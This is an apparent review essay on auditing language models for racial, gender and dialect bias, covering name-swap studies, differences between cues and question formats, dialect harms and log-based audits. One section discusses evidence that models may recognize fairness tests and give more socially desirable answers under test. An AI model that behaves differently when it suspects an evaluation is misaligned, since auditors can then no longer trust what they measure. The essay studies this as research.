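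Answers can change with the name even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-OSS-120B, a 2025 model, gave different answers to the two names in 2,803 pairs, or 11.7 percent. The answer was yes only for the white name in 1,382 pairs and only for the Black name in 1,421, so the average gap was 0.16 percentage points. Some of these differences are probably noise, even though Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero.

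### Small averages and large individual gaps

An employer may also have a model summarize résumés for a recruiter or another model. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly one million such summaries with four models. They built 1,073 résumés from standard descriptions of job tasks, matched them with real job postings, and put eight names on each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth that judged how well the applicant fit the job. The researchers told the models to write "they" instead of "he" or "she", and almost every summary left out the applicant's name.

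The groups' summaries were nearly identical on average. They differed in length by at most 0.71 words or punctuation marks, in summaries that averaged between 85 and 119. Sentiment, scored from −1 to 1, differed by at most about 0.01. Some of these differences were statistically significant, but only because the sample was so large.

Nghiem and colleagues also ran every prompt twice with the same name to measure how much the wording varied by chance. Changing the name altered the wording slightly more than rerunning the prompt did, especially toward the end of the summary and in the three open-source models. The facts stayed mostly the same, but the judgment in the fourth sentence occasionally changed more sharply. When the researchers had a language model make hiring decisions from the summaries, these changes made its decisions less stable, but no group consistently gained or lost, a pattern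 they call "symmetric instability". An audit that compares only group averages would miss this instability, even though it could cause an applicant to lose an interview.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found similarly mixed results with Indian names. They compared surnames common among the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with special protection under India's constitution, with other Indian surnames. Four models scored 80 versions of each résumé from 0 to 100, and the type of surname had no statistically significant effect.

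Scores for two names sometimes differed greatly. For one software job, GPT-OSS-120B gave 55 to "Pooja Nadar", whose surname was in the protected category, and 78 to "Pooja Duraisamy", whose surname was not. For a legal job, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave 78 to "Sneha Yadav", from the protected category, and 55 to "Sneha Jha". In each pair, the two names received equal scores on a stronger version of the same résumé. However, Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and with so many names, jobs and models, some large gaps would appear by chance.

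They also tested 400 first names from five groups: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian. After correction for multiple tests, Nemotron-3-Ultra had 29 significant differences between groups and the other three models had none. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave one surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under Hispanic men's names and 85 under South Asian women's names. Averaging the results would have made this look like a small problem shared by all four models.

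Some preferences between names have nothing to do with demographic groups. In tests for *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku picked "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had chosen names that would not signal a difference in race.

### Pain treatment and the limits of a null result

Doctors in the United States treat the pain of racial minorities less than that of white patients, and Young and Matthews wanted to know whether language models had learned to do the same. In their second study, they tested 17 models in 24 configurations, for example with step-by-step reasoning turned on or off. They made 1,386 comparisons with the white male patient, just over half of them on the 50 added cases, which a clinician had written.

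They found no sign of it. Only 25 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, and none survived correction across the whole study. Six survived correction within a single configuration, and all six favored Black patients. In one of them, the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to white men. All six came from prompts that stated the patient's race and sex outright.

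On the clinician's 50 cases, the data ruled out any difference in pain ratings larger than about a quarter of a point on the 0-to-10 scale. The opioid results were much less precise. Covering every comparison required a margin of 16.3 percentage points for offering an opioid and 15.7 for recommending a high dose, so a gap of about 16 points would still fit the data in the least certain comparisons. But of the 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid, 229 fell within a margin of 10 points and 170 within a margin of 5.

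In a study of emergency care by human clinicians, 45 percent of women and 56 percent of men with similar pain scores received an opioid, a gap of 11 points. Young and Matthews's first study could not rule out a gap that large, but most comparisons in the second study could. Even a margin of 5 points leaves room for a gap of 2 or 3 points, about the size of the racial gap that GPT-3.5-turbo showed in hiring. A gap that small could affect many patients if many hospitals used the same model.

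The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the patient's identity. For the same cases and the same white male patient, gemma3 recommended the high dose 6 percent of the time and llama3.2 93 percent of the time. Even two copies of the same Gemma model, run at different numerical precision and with different software, differed by about 25 percentage points in how often they recommended the high dose. A hospital therefore cannot rely on an audit of one setup to predict another's recommendations.

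### Why the results differ

Gao and colleagues suggest that the direction of bias changed because of post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suspect that post-training also caused the advantages they found for women and non-white applicants. Neither team tested this explanation.

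The evidence that older models behaved differently is also limited, because Gao and colleagues had only one model from 2023. Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favored non-white people. GPT-3.5 favored men in Gao and colleagues' audit but women in An and colleagues'. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* points out that two further audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5 also disagreed. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, and the other found none.

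Differences between tasks better explain some of these conflicts. GPT-4o penalized women's names when Salinas and colleagues asked it for advice, but gave women higher scores when An and colleagues asked it to rate résumés. Developers may have trained their models to be careful about hiring because it is an obvious place to look for discrimination. A question about what to offer for a used bicycle is less obvious, and the model may base its answer on a guess about the seller's wealth. None of these audits tested that idea. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the format of the question can matter as much as the names.

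Some apparent conflicts may come from how researchers group the results. Most of the models that An and colleagues tested penalized Black men, while Gao and colleagues found no penalty for Black names in any model released after 2023. But Gao and colleagues combined men and women when measuring racial gaps, so an advantage for Black women could be hiding a penalty for Black men.

Low statistical power can explain some null results. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 pairs of letters for applicants to surgical training and found no broad gender difference. With 30 pairs, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8/√30, or half a standard deviation of the within-pair differences, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect. Low power does not explain the null results in the largest audits. For GPT-5.4-mini,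 Gao and colleagues' interval excludes any racial gap larger than about half a percentage point in either direction.

Large reported effects can mislead too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports differences in résumé ratings with a Cohen's d above 2, where 0.8 usually counts as large. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups, so even a small difference produces a large d when a model gives nearly the same score every time. If the standard deviation is one point on a 100-point scale, a two-point difference gives a d of 2. The researchers acknowledge that this partly explains their highest values.

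Correction for multiple tests matters most for borderline results. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the results for two of the nine models that favored Black names are no longer significant after correction for 14 tests, while the clearest differences remain significant. In the pain audit, significance depends on which tests are counted together. The smallest p-value was about 0.0007, which is below Holm's threshold for the smallest of seven tests (0.05/7, or about 0.007). Across all 1,386 tests, a single result would need a p-value below about 0.00004 (0.05/1,386) to remain significant on its own. A hospital considering only that model might reasonably correct for its seven tests, but someone asking whether models in general treat patients differently should use the stricter correction.

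Publication habits have probably exaggerated some effects, but it is hard to know by how much because unpublished audits leave no record. A small audit reaches statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so if journals and researchers prefer significant results, published effects will be too large on average. This would inflate advantages as well as penalties, so it cannot by itself explain why the direction changed. An audit that covers many models and industries is also more likely to find apparent bias by chance. None of the 36 comparisons that Vohra and Ravikiran planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

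## How the cue and the question format change the result

Most of the audits described so far attached a name to each case and had a model judge one case at a time. Chatbot users also reveal who they are through their dialect or their earlier conversations, and an employer may ask a model to compare several applicants at once. These audits may therefore be a poor guide to how models treat people in real use.

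### Four ways to signal the same group

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. They built 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether someone has broken the law. They ran the prompts on three models, Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2, which had to answer with yes, no or a dollar figure. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. The researchers signaled identity in four ways:

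- **Name.** A line before the question gave the user's first name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three separate lists.
- **Dialect.** A language model rewrote the question in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and a native speaker reviewed the results.
- **Earlier conversation.** The question followed a real exchange between a chatbot and a person from the group, a method that Kearney and colleagues had introduced.
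- **Explicit label.** A line before the question stated, for example, that the user was a Black male.

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without any cue. If two cues for the same group were interchangeable, they would move the same answers in the same direction by similar amounts, and the correlation between their effects would be close to 1.

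| Cues compared, for the same racial group | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other types of cue | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other types of cue | 0.49 |

The three lists had few names in common, so an auditor who replaces one good list with another should expect a similar result. Replacing names with dialect changes the result more. The average correlation was 0.98 when the researchers changed the user's race but kept the type of cue, and only 0.66 when they changed the type of cue but kept the race.

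These correlations cannot show whether a model treats one group worse on average. If a model suggested $2,000 less to every Black user than to every white user, the two sets of answers would still be perfectly correlated. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average answers for Black and white users, separately for each cue, in all nine combinations of model and task.

In eight of the nine, at least one cue indicated an advantage for Black users and another indicated an advantage for white users, and their 95 percent intervals did not overlap. The comparison of men and women also gave opposite results in eight of the nine. In other cases, only the size of the gap changed. For instance, Llama-3.1 was less likely to answer yes to legal questions from Black users, but the size of the difference varied with the cue.

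The researchers then used the direction that most cues agreed on as a reference. A single cue pointed the other way 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for sex. These rates measure disagreement rather than error, because the majority could be wrong. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but dialect did in six of the nine combinations for race. Names also tended to produce gaps close to zero, while dialect and explicit labels often produced larger ones. The small average gaps in recent name-swap audits are therefore weak evidence about how the same models treat people who write in AAVE.

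### What a model picks up from a cue

The results disagree partly because some cues barely signal race to a model. Tonneau and colleagues showed the models the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. With an explicit label, Llama-3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified Black users more than 99 percent of the time, and OLMo2 did so 65 percent of the time. With names, the rate was 5 to 11 percent for Llama-3.1 and 9 to 36 percent for GPT-5.2, depending on the list of names. With dialect, it was 14.5 percent for Llama-3.1 and 9.7 percent for GPT-5.2. With earlier conversations, it was less than 2 percent for all three models.

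A name-swap audit that finds no gap may therefore have tested a model that never connected the names with race. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they did not check for this in their audit. The low rates may exaggerate the problem, though, because a model may answer "unknown" if its developers trained it not to guess people's race, even if the name still affects its advice. Tonneau and colleagues also used only first names, and a full name may be a stronger signal.

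The model's own guess about race predicted its answers better than the race the cue was meant to signal. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, a difference in guessed race was associated with a difference of $1,239. A difference in intended race was associated with a difference of only $238, which was not statistically significant.

Cues also change the text in ways unrelated to race. Earlier conversations raised the prompts' reading level, measured in school grades, and AAVE lowered it. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. The wording alone can evidently change a model's answers. OLMo2 never guessed from AAVE that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger racial gaps in its answers than in any other model's. OLMo2's average answer was 8 percent higher for AAVE in one task and 8 percent lower in another.

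In the notation Y(x, c), changing a name changes only the cue c, not the request x. Changing the dialect changes both, so the result combines the effect of sounding Black with the effect of phrasing a question differently. For a user who writes in AAVE, the harm may be the same whichever effect causes it, but the remedy may differ. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that real users employ and reporting the result for each, because an average would hide disagreement between cues.

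### Dialect and the quality of answers

A 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues has greatly influenced research on dialect bias in language models. It adapted the matched-guise experiment, in which listeners judge speakers who express the same content in different dialects (Abdullah and Orji, 2026, *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*). Hofmann and colleagues gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAVE and one in standard American English, and measured the probability the models assigned to various adjectives as descriptions of the writer.

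Most of the models associated African American Vernacular English with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes of African Americans recorded since the 1930s. When the prompt named the writer's race, the associations were more favorable. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more polite and helpful, widened this difference. A model could therefore do well in an audit that uses explicit racial labels but badly in one that uses dialect.

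Abdullah and Orji applied the method to housing. They took 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured which adjectives ten models associated with the writer as a tenant, neighbor or roommate. All ten associated AAVE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, drew more favorable adjectives than standard American English for tenants but less favorable ones as the relationship became more personal. Since both Nigerian varieties point to the same nationality and race, the difference between them suggests that a dialect's prestige matters too. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, which two native speakers checked, and the study measured the probability of adjectives rather than decisions about tenants.

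Both studies used a collection of tweets that Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, consider unsuitable for the purpose. Online workers had rewritten AAVE tweets in standard English, following instructions to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons. Some workers also removed swear words, although they had been told to keep most of them. In more than 10 percent of pairs, the AAVE tweet contained more swearing than the rewrite. Some of the apparent penalty for dialect may therefore be a penalty for swearing or informality.

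Harvey and colleagues tested whether Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, answers questions equally well in different dialects. They took Amazon's published example questions and used a program that applies linguists' rules to rewrite them in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions without capital letters or punctuation, and others with typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts.

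Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than in standard English. Many of the errors came from questions that left out a form of the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, such as "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus failed on 25 of 36 such product questions (69 percent), typically searching for other products instead of answering. When the same questions included the verb, it failed on 6 of 108 (6 percent).

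A name-swap audit in standard English would have missed this failure because every question would have included the verb. The failure doesn't require any stereotype about the customer. Harvey and colleagues expect that training Rufus on common grammatical patterns could greatly reduce it. They caution that tests with computer-generated dialect show bias against a kind of text, which is weaker evidence than questions from real speakers. The harm to Black or Singaporean customers depends on how often they write to a shopping chatbot this way, which an experiment with invented prompts cannot measure.

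### Comparing two texts side by side

Putting two dialects in the same prompt may increase the bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When each prompt contained one tweet, the models generally rated the standard English version better. The gap for articulateness was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the paired differences. When each prompt contained both tweets, most gaps grew, and the average effect size for DeepSeek-V3 rose by 52 percent.

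Real uses such as shortlisting job applicants often involve direct comparison, so tests of one text at a time could underestimate the bias. But the pattern did not hold consistently in the other versions of Llama the researchers tested. They also used the tweet pairs that Harvey and colleagues criticize. Showing the texts side by side also makes differences in swearing and punctuation easier to notice.

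When Kondapally and colleagues stated which dialect each tweet was in, the side-by-side gaps grew even larger for two of the three models. This seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, who found more favorable associations when the prompt explicitly named a race. But developers may have done more to prevent models from disparaging a race than a dialect.

### Rating one case or ranking several

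Question format might also explain why name-swap audits produce conflicting results. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge 600 appeals for help with rent, medical costs or education. The names in the appeals signaled four racial groups and two sexes. The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several by priority, or divided $10,000 among several. The table compares each group with white claimants, and positive numbers mean the group was treated better.

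| Group | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

Lukk concludes that the format can change the direction of bias. The evidence is clear only for Asian claimants, because the interval for the Hispanic ranking penalty included zero. The racial effects were also small. In the $10,000 task, people whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more than people who had caused their own need, several times the typical difference between racial groups.

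The question format does not explain every conflict between audits. Tamkin and colleagues found advantages for Black people, while Salinas and colleagues found disadvantages, even though both asked about one person at a time.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also appears in hiring, lending and emergency triage by sending 40,726 requests to five newer models. Their main test, chosen before they collected any data, was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants differed between rating and ranking. It differed by 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17. None of the 12 such comparisons across groups and domains was significant, and neither were any of the 36 planned comparisons between groups.

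The interval for the main test includes a reversal as large as Lukk's, so the equivalence tests described earlier are better evidence. Those tests ruled out a ranking penalty that large for Black job applicants, but not for Asian applicants, for whom Lukk's reversal was clearest. In lending and triage, the audit could reliably detect only ranking gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so it could easily have missed a penalty of Lukk's size.

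Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. The estimates were in the same directions as Lukk's, but neither was statistically significant. Asian claimants had a ranking penalty of 0.064 positions, and Black claimants had a rating advantage of 0.193 points. Vohra and Ravikiran suspect that something about the aid appeals produces the reversal. Another possible reason is that they allowed equal ranks, whereas earlier side-by-side audits forced models to choose an order.

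The order of the applications seemed to matter at least as much as race or sex. Being listed first moved an application up by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations. The estimates are too uncertain to show that the order effect was larger. An auditor can cancel this effect by rotating the order, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. An employer who always lists applicants in order of arrival would give the earliest one a small advantage.

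### When a model can recognize the test

A side-by-side audit can be transparent or disguised. In a transparent audit, each prompt contains the same application several times under different names, which makes the purpose fairly obvious. In a disguised audit, the applications also differ in quality. The auditor rotates the names across many prompts so that each group's names appear equally often on strong and weak applications and in early and late positions. The auditor can then measure the effect of the names across the whole set, but not from any single prompt.

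Lukk found that when appeals differed only in race or only in gender, the typical model always split the $10,000 equally. In disguised sets, it did so only 2 percent of the time for race and 28 percent for gender. The average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121, and the gap between men and women rose from $25 to $102.

Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate bias, but some of this increase may be noise. The dollar figures average each model's absolute gap, so positive and negative errors do not cancel. If the true gap were zero and each estimate had a standard error of $100, the average absolute gap would still be about $80. Equal splitting removes this noise along with any bias.

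Lukk gives three possible explanations for the equal splits. The models may detect a test and respond in a socially desirable way. They may have learned to treat prompts that look like bias tests differently, without recognizing this prompt's purpose. Or they may be right to treat identical appeals equally. Lukk notes that models rarely split the money equally when the appeals gave different reasons for the need, which suggests that the models take special care about race and gender. But a reason for needing money can affect who deserves it, so those appeals differed in a way that identical appeals with different names do not.

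Vohra and Ravikiran included a better control. They showed models one application four times, under names from the same racial group and sex, and varied only a hobby or neighborhood. The models ranked all four equally every time, as they did when the names signaled different races. The ties are therefore not evidence that the models take special care about race. They are also weak evidence about real decisions, because real applicants' qualifications are almost never identical.

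Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the models recognized the audit by showing each model its earlier request in a new session and asking what the request was for. In one version of the question, the model chose from a list of purposes that included a fairness test, and in the other it answered in its own words.

| What the request contained | Chose a fairness test from the list | Described one in its own words |
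|---|---|---|
| One application, names from four races | 100% | 89% |
| One application, four hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Applications of different quality, names from four races | 70% | 2% |
| Applications of different quality, names from one group | 74% | 5% |
| A single application | 50% | 0% |

The requests in the fourth row contained no comparison between races or sexes, yet the models called 74 percent of them fairness tests when that option was on the list, evidently because the list suggested the answer. Vohra and Ravikiran treat the rate from the list as an upper limit on recognition and the rate from open answers as a lower limit. They scored the open answers by searching for keywords and did not check that method separately.

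An answer given afterward also cannot show that recognizing the audit influenced the original decision. Lukk cites a study by Gao and Kreiss in which prompts that looked like evaluations drew more socially desirable answers about gender, so the concern is reasonable. If recognizing an audit makes a model more careful, the audit measures how the model behaves during tests, not in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran could not test this because the requests with identical applications were also the ones that the models recognized.

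The problem is probably smaller for audits that present one application at a time, as most in the previous section did. The model has no second résumé to compare, and no model described a single application as a fairness test when answering in its own words. When choosing from a list, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the fairness test option for 96 percent of single applications and Claude Sonnet 5 picked it for 10 percent, so the risk may differ between models.

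### Whether race can change while all else stays equal

Even a perfectly disguised audit assumes that an auditor can change race or sex and nothing else. Greiner and Rubin argued in 2011 that a researcher can change the race an employer perceives, as a name on a résumé does. They were answering critics who had objected that nobody can change a person's race at the moment an employer reads an application.

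Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this answer leaves a deeper problem. In her view, slavery, segregation and other institutions created racial categories and gave them social meanings that affect how people interpret everything else about a person. She contrasts race with freckles, which someone could add to a face without changing what anything else about the person means. She holds that a modified version of her argument applies to sex.

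She gives the example of a high school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left schools in Black and white neighborhoods with different average quality, so an employer may value the same diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. A researcher could name a mostly white school on both résumés, but that would make the Black applicant unusual and might prompt other assumptions. An integrated school would be unusual for both applicants in many cities. On this view, even résumés with the same wording cannot describe two people who differ only in race.

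Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, apply the argument to what people infer from a name. Black-sounding names prompt beliefs about criminal records as well as social class. The data cannot show whether those beliefs are part of perceiving someone as Black. If they are, an auditor who matches names on class removes part of the effect of race instead of isolating it.

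Adding more information does not necessarily solve this. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine that police arrest a Black person and a white person in the same poor, largely Black neighborhood. A prosecutor may see the Black person's presence there as expected and the white person's as surprising. The same could happen in a résumé audit that gives both applicants the same address.

Salinas and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes placed a white home seller in a more expensive neighborhood. An auditor could treat this as an effect of class that distorts the measured effect of race, or as the way racial bias works. In *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2022) similarly asks when an algorithm's decision based on something correlated with race counts as a decision based on race. She argues that separating the causal effects of race cannot answer this question without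 an account of what race is.

Defenders of name-swap audits can reply that an audit measures the effect of a signal, regardless of what race is. This reply is especially strong for language models, because the auditor knows exactly which characters changed. Kohler-Hausmann denies that audits isolate the effect of race, but she considers them valuable and accepts that they can reveal discrimination. In her view, they do so because people share a moral judgment that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response.

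The reply supports a narrower claim than auditors often want to make. An effect of the name Jamal includes the effect of any class or age the name suggests, and it may not hold for other signals of race. To generalize from the name to perceived race, Greiner and Rubin's approach has to assume that the outcome doesn't depend on how the perception arises. The experiments by Tonneau and colleagues are strong evidence against that assumption for language models, since different cues for the same race produced gaps in opposite directions.

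A name-swap audit also leaves out the harm from earlier discrimination, such as a worse school or a shorter work history, because it holds the résumé fixed. That harm appears in the part of a disparity that comes from differences between the requests themselves.

Finally, the reply does not establish that a measured effect is unfair. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider a finding that prosecutors charge white people more often than Black people who have the same number of past arrests. Someone who thinks prosecutors should allow for heavier policing of Black people would not call this discrimination against white people. A similar dispute arises when models rate the same résumé slightly higher under a Black name. Motive makes no difference under Kline and colleagues' definition of disparate treatment by employers. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would first ask whether identical résumés from people with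 unequal opportunities should get identical scores.

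## How log studies separate unfair treatment from differences in what people ask

In a name-swap audit, the researcher makes sure that two people ask for the same thing, which real users rarely do. If a chatbot fails one group more often than another in a usage log, the researcher still has to work out how much of the gap comes from the chatbot and how much from the requests.

### What researchers can read from a log

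*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) describes the two public logs. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. It records the text of each conversation, the time, the exact model version, the settings that control the model's randomness, and a coded form of the user's internet address. LMSYS comes from a demonstration site where visitors chose among many models, and it has no times, user identifiers or settings. Neither log records the user's race or sex.

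Researchers also need an outcome to compare across groups. Refusals are the easiest to recognize, but they are rare. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that models refused about 2.5 percent of the time in replies sampled from LMSYS and less than 1 percent in those from WildChat. If a model refused one group 1 percent of the time and another 1.5 percent, a study would need nearly 8,000 independent replies per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

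Researchers can also have people or another language model grade the replies, which can catch wrong answers that users believed. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for this grading. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of chatbots that carry out tasks for customers, found that satisfaction gave almost no information about whether the chatbot had completed the task. In its airline tests, the chatbot had failed in 325 of the 523 conversations that an automatic rater judged satisfying.

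The user's next message can also reveal a bad reply, because people rephrase the question, point out or correct a mistake, or ask for something the reply left out. Liu and colleagues labeled such feedback by hand in 109 conversations and then had GPT-4o-mini look for it. The model found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none. If the model missed more complaints in one dialect than in another, a log study could report a disparity that the chatbot had not caused.

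*TRACE* (2026) counts an abrupt end to a session as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction, but a user who got what they wanted may also leave abruptly. Praise is ambiguous too, since Liu and colleagues found that some users praised a model for going along with an inappropriate request.

### How a gap can arise without unequal treatment

Suppose a chatbot fails on 5 percent of easy requests and 25 percent of hard ones, whoever sends them. Group A sends mostly easy requests, and group B sends mostly hard ones.

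| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 25 = 9% |
| Group B | 40% | 60% | 0.40 × 5 + 0.60 × 25 = 17% |

The chatbot fails group B almost twice as often, although it would handle any given request equally well from either group. Difficulty is a confounder, since the whole 8-point disparity comes from differences in how hard the groups' requests are.

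Confounding can also hide unfair treatment. Suppose the chatbot's failure rate is 8 percentage points higher for group A than for group B on every kind of request, so it fails on 13 percent of A's easy requests and 33 percent of A's hard ones. Group A's overall failure rate is then 0.80 × 13 + 0.20 × 33 = 17 percent, the same as group B's. A researcher who compared only the overall rates would find no disparity.

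Outcomes in real logs vary with the task. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that 49 percent of messages ask for information or advice and 40 percent ask the chatbot to do something, such as draft a document. The requests for information or advice got the highest quality ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, found that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed significantly between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation. Two groups that use a chatbot for different tasks will probably give it different average ratings, even if it serves them equally well.

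### Comparing requests of the same kind

The usual remedy is to compare the groups within each kind of request and then average the differences. Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, set out when this works. If x stands for a kind of request, such as "easy" or "hard", the formula is:

adjusted gap = sum over x of [average outcome for A's requests of kind x − average outcome for B's requests of kind x] × share of all requests that are of kind x

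In the first example, both differences are zero, so the adjusted gap is zero. In the second, both are 8 points, so the adjusted gap is 8 points, which is the size of the hidden penalty. In general, the adjusted gap equals the average cue effect over the requests in the log if two assumptions hold.

The first assumption is that no confounder goes unmeasured. Among requests recorded as the same kind, the user's group must be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. This assumption can fail even when a study measures the right confounder, if the measurement is inaccurate. Suppose the chatbot treats everyone equally, as in the first example, but the researcher's software mislabels the difficulty of 20 percent of requests. Some requests labeled easy are then actually hard, and more of these come from group B.

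| Label | Group A failure rate | Group B failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6.2% | 10.5% |
| Hard | 15.0% | 22.1% |

If the groups send equal numbers of requests, the adjustment reduces the gap from 8 points to 5.5 instead of to zero. A gap that shrinks after a rough adjustment but doesn't disappear is therefore weak evidence of unfair treatment.

The second assumption is overlap, which means that every kind of request comes from both groups. If only group B asks about visas, the log contains no visa questions from group A for comparison. Researchers can check overlap in the data and drop requests that have no counterpart, but their result then covers only the requests that remain. They cannot check for an unrecorded confounder, but they can calculate how strong one would have to be to explain the result.

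More data doesn't correct for a missing confounder. Gaebler and colleagues simulated a prosecutor's decisions about whom to charge, using data sets of 100,000 people. When they left out the police report, which influenced the prosecutor, their 95 percent intervals contained the true amount of discrimination at most 30 percent of the time. Including the report raised that to between 94 and 96 percent.

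Sorting requests into finer categories makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer requests in each category. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) sorted users' messages to companion chatbots into five types, such as expressions of distress and requests for help, and compared how each chatbot responded to different groups of users within each type. For the chatbot Replika, they had only 45 users to divide by sex, age or mental health, and they treat these comparisons as exploratory. When researchers need to adjust for many features, they often use a regression. This lets them use sparse categories, but they have to assume that each feature affects the outcome in a regular way.

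### The Bing audit

The model case is *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics* (Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2017), which used Microsoft's own logs to study its search engine, Bing. The data covered two weeks of US searches in February 2016 by users who had given their age and sex when they registered. It included 32 million impressions, or views of a results page, from 4 million users.

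The researchers measured satisfaction in four ways:

- how often users reworded a search
- how many results they clicked
- how many of the pages they clicked held them for more than 30 seconds
- a combined score for the outcome of the search and the effort it took

Older users appeared more satisfied than younger ones on all four measures, while men and women scored about the same. But older and younger users also searched for different things. About 30 percent of older users made searches for a particular website, which are usually less ambiguous, compared with 13 percent of younger users. Younger users were more likely to make rare searches.

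To account for this, Mehrotra and colleagues first matched searches as closely as they could. They kept only searches meant to reach a particular website, using queries with at least ten impressions from every group. The matched searches also had to have the same first eight results and the same final successful click, defined as one that ended the search and led to a page where the user stayed for more than 30 seconds. Most of the variation by age disappeared, and there was still no difference between men and women.

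Matching left 1.2 million impressions (less than 4 percent of the original data) and 19,000 of the 16 million distinct queries. Most of these queries were popular, and users scored much better on them than on searches in general. The result is good evidence that Bing served people of different ages about equally well on common, easy searches, but it provides little evidence about rare or ambiguous ones, where a search engine is more likely to fail.

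The researchers therefore also fitted a multilevel model, a regression that estimates a separate pattern for each combination of age, sex and topic but draws on the other combinations when data are scarce. In simplified form:

expected score = baseline for this age, sex and topic + (slope for this age, sex and topic × difficulty of the query)

The model was fitted to a random sample of 1.4 million impressions of all kinds. Older users still scored slightly better, and the difference in successful clicks was larger on difficult queries. However, the model did not control for what users wanted. For example, one person who types "jaguar" may be looking for the car and another for the animal.

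Finally, they compared 2.7 billion pairs of impressions in which people from different groups had typed the same query. They counted one person as more satisfied only if the difference on the measure was too large to be likely to come from age or sex affecting the measure itself, or if only one of them had reworded the search. The estimated chance that the older person was more satisfied stayed close to 50 percent, though slightly above it.

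The same method showed a similar gap between age groups for a competing search engine. Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured difference between the groups explains both results, because two independently built search engines are unlikely to favor the same users.

The researchers may have affected all of these results by discarding users whose stated age or sex did not match a prediction based on their searches. This removes people who registered with false details, but also people whose searches are unusual for their age or sex, and a search engine may serve those people worse.

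### When the same behavior means different things

Even when two searches match, the users' behavior may not mean the same thing. Mehrotra and colleagues warn that older people may read more slowly. Suppose a younger user needs 20 seconds to see that a page is useless and an older user needs 35. If any visit longer than 30 seconds counts as a success, the older user's visit is counted as one even though the page helped neither of them. Laboratory evidence on age and reading speed is mixed, so nobody knows how much this affected the Bing results.

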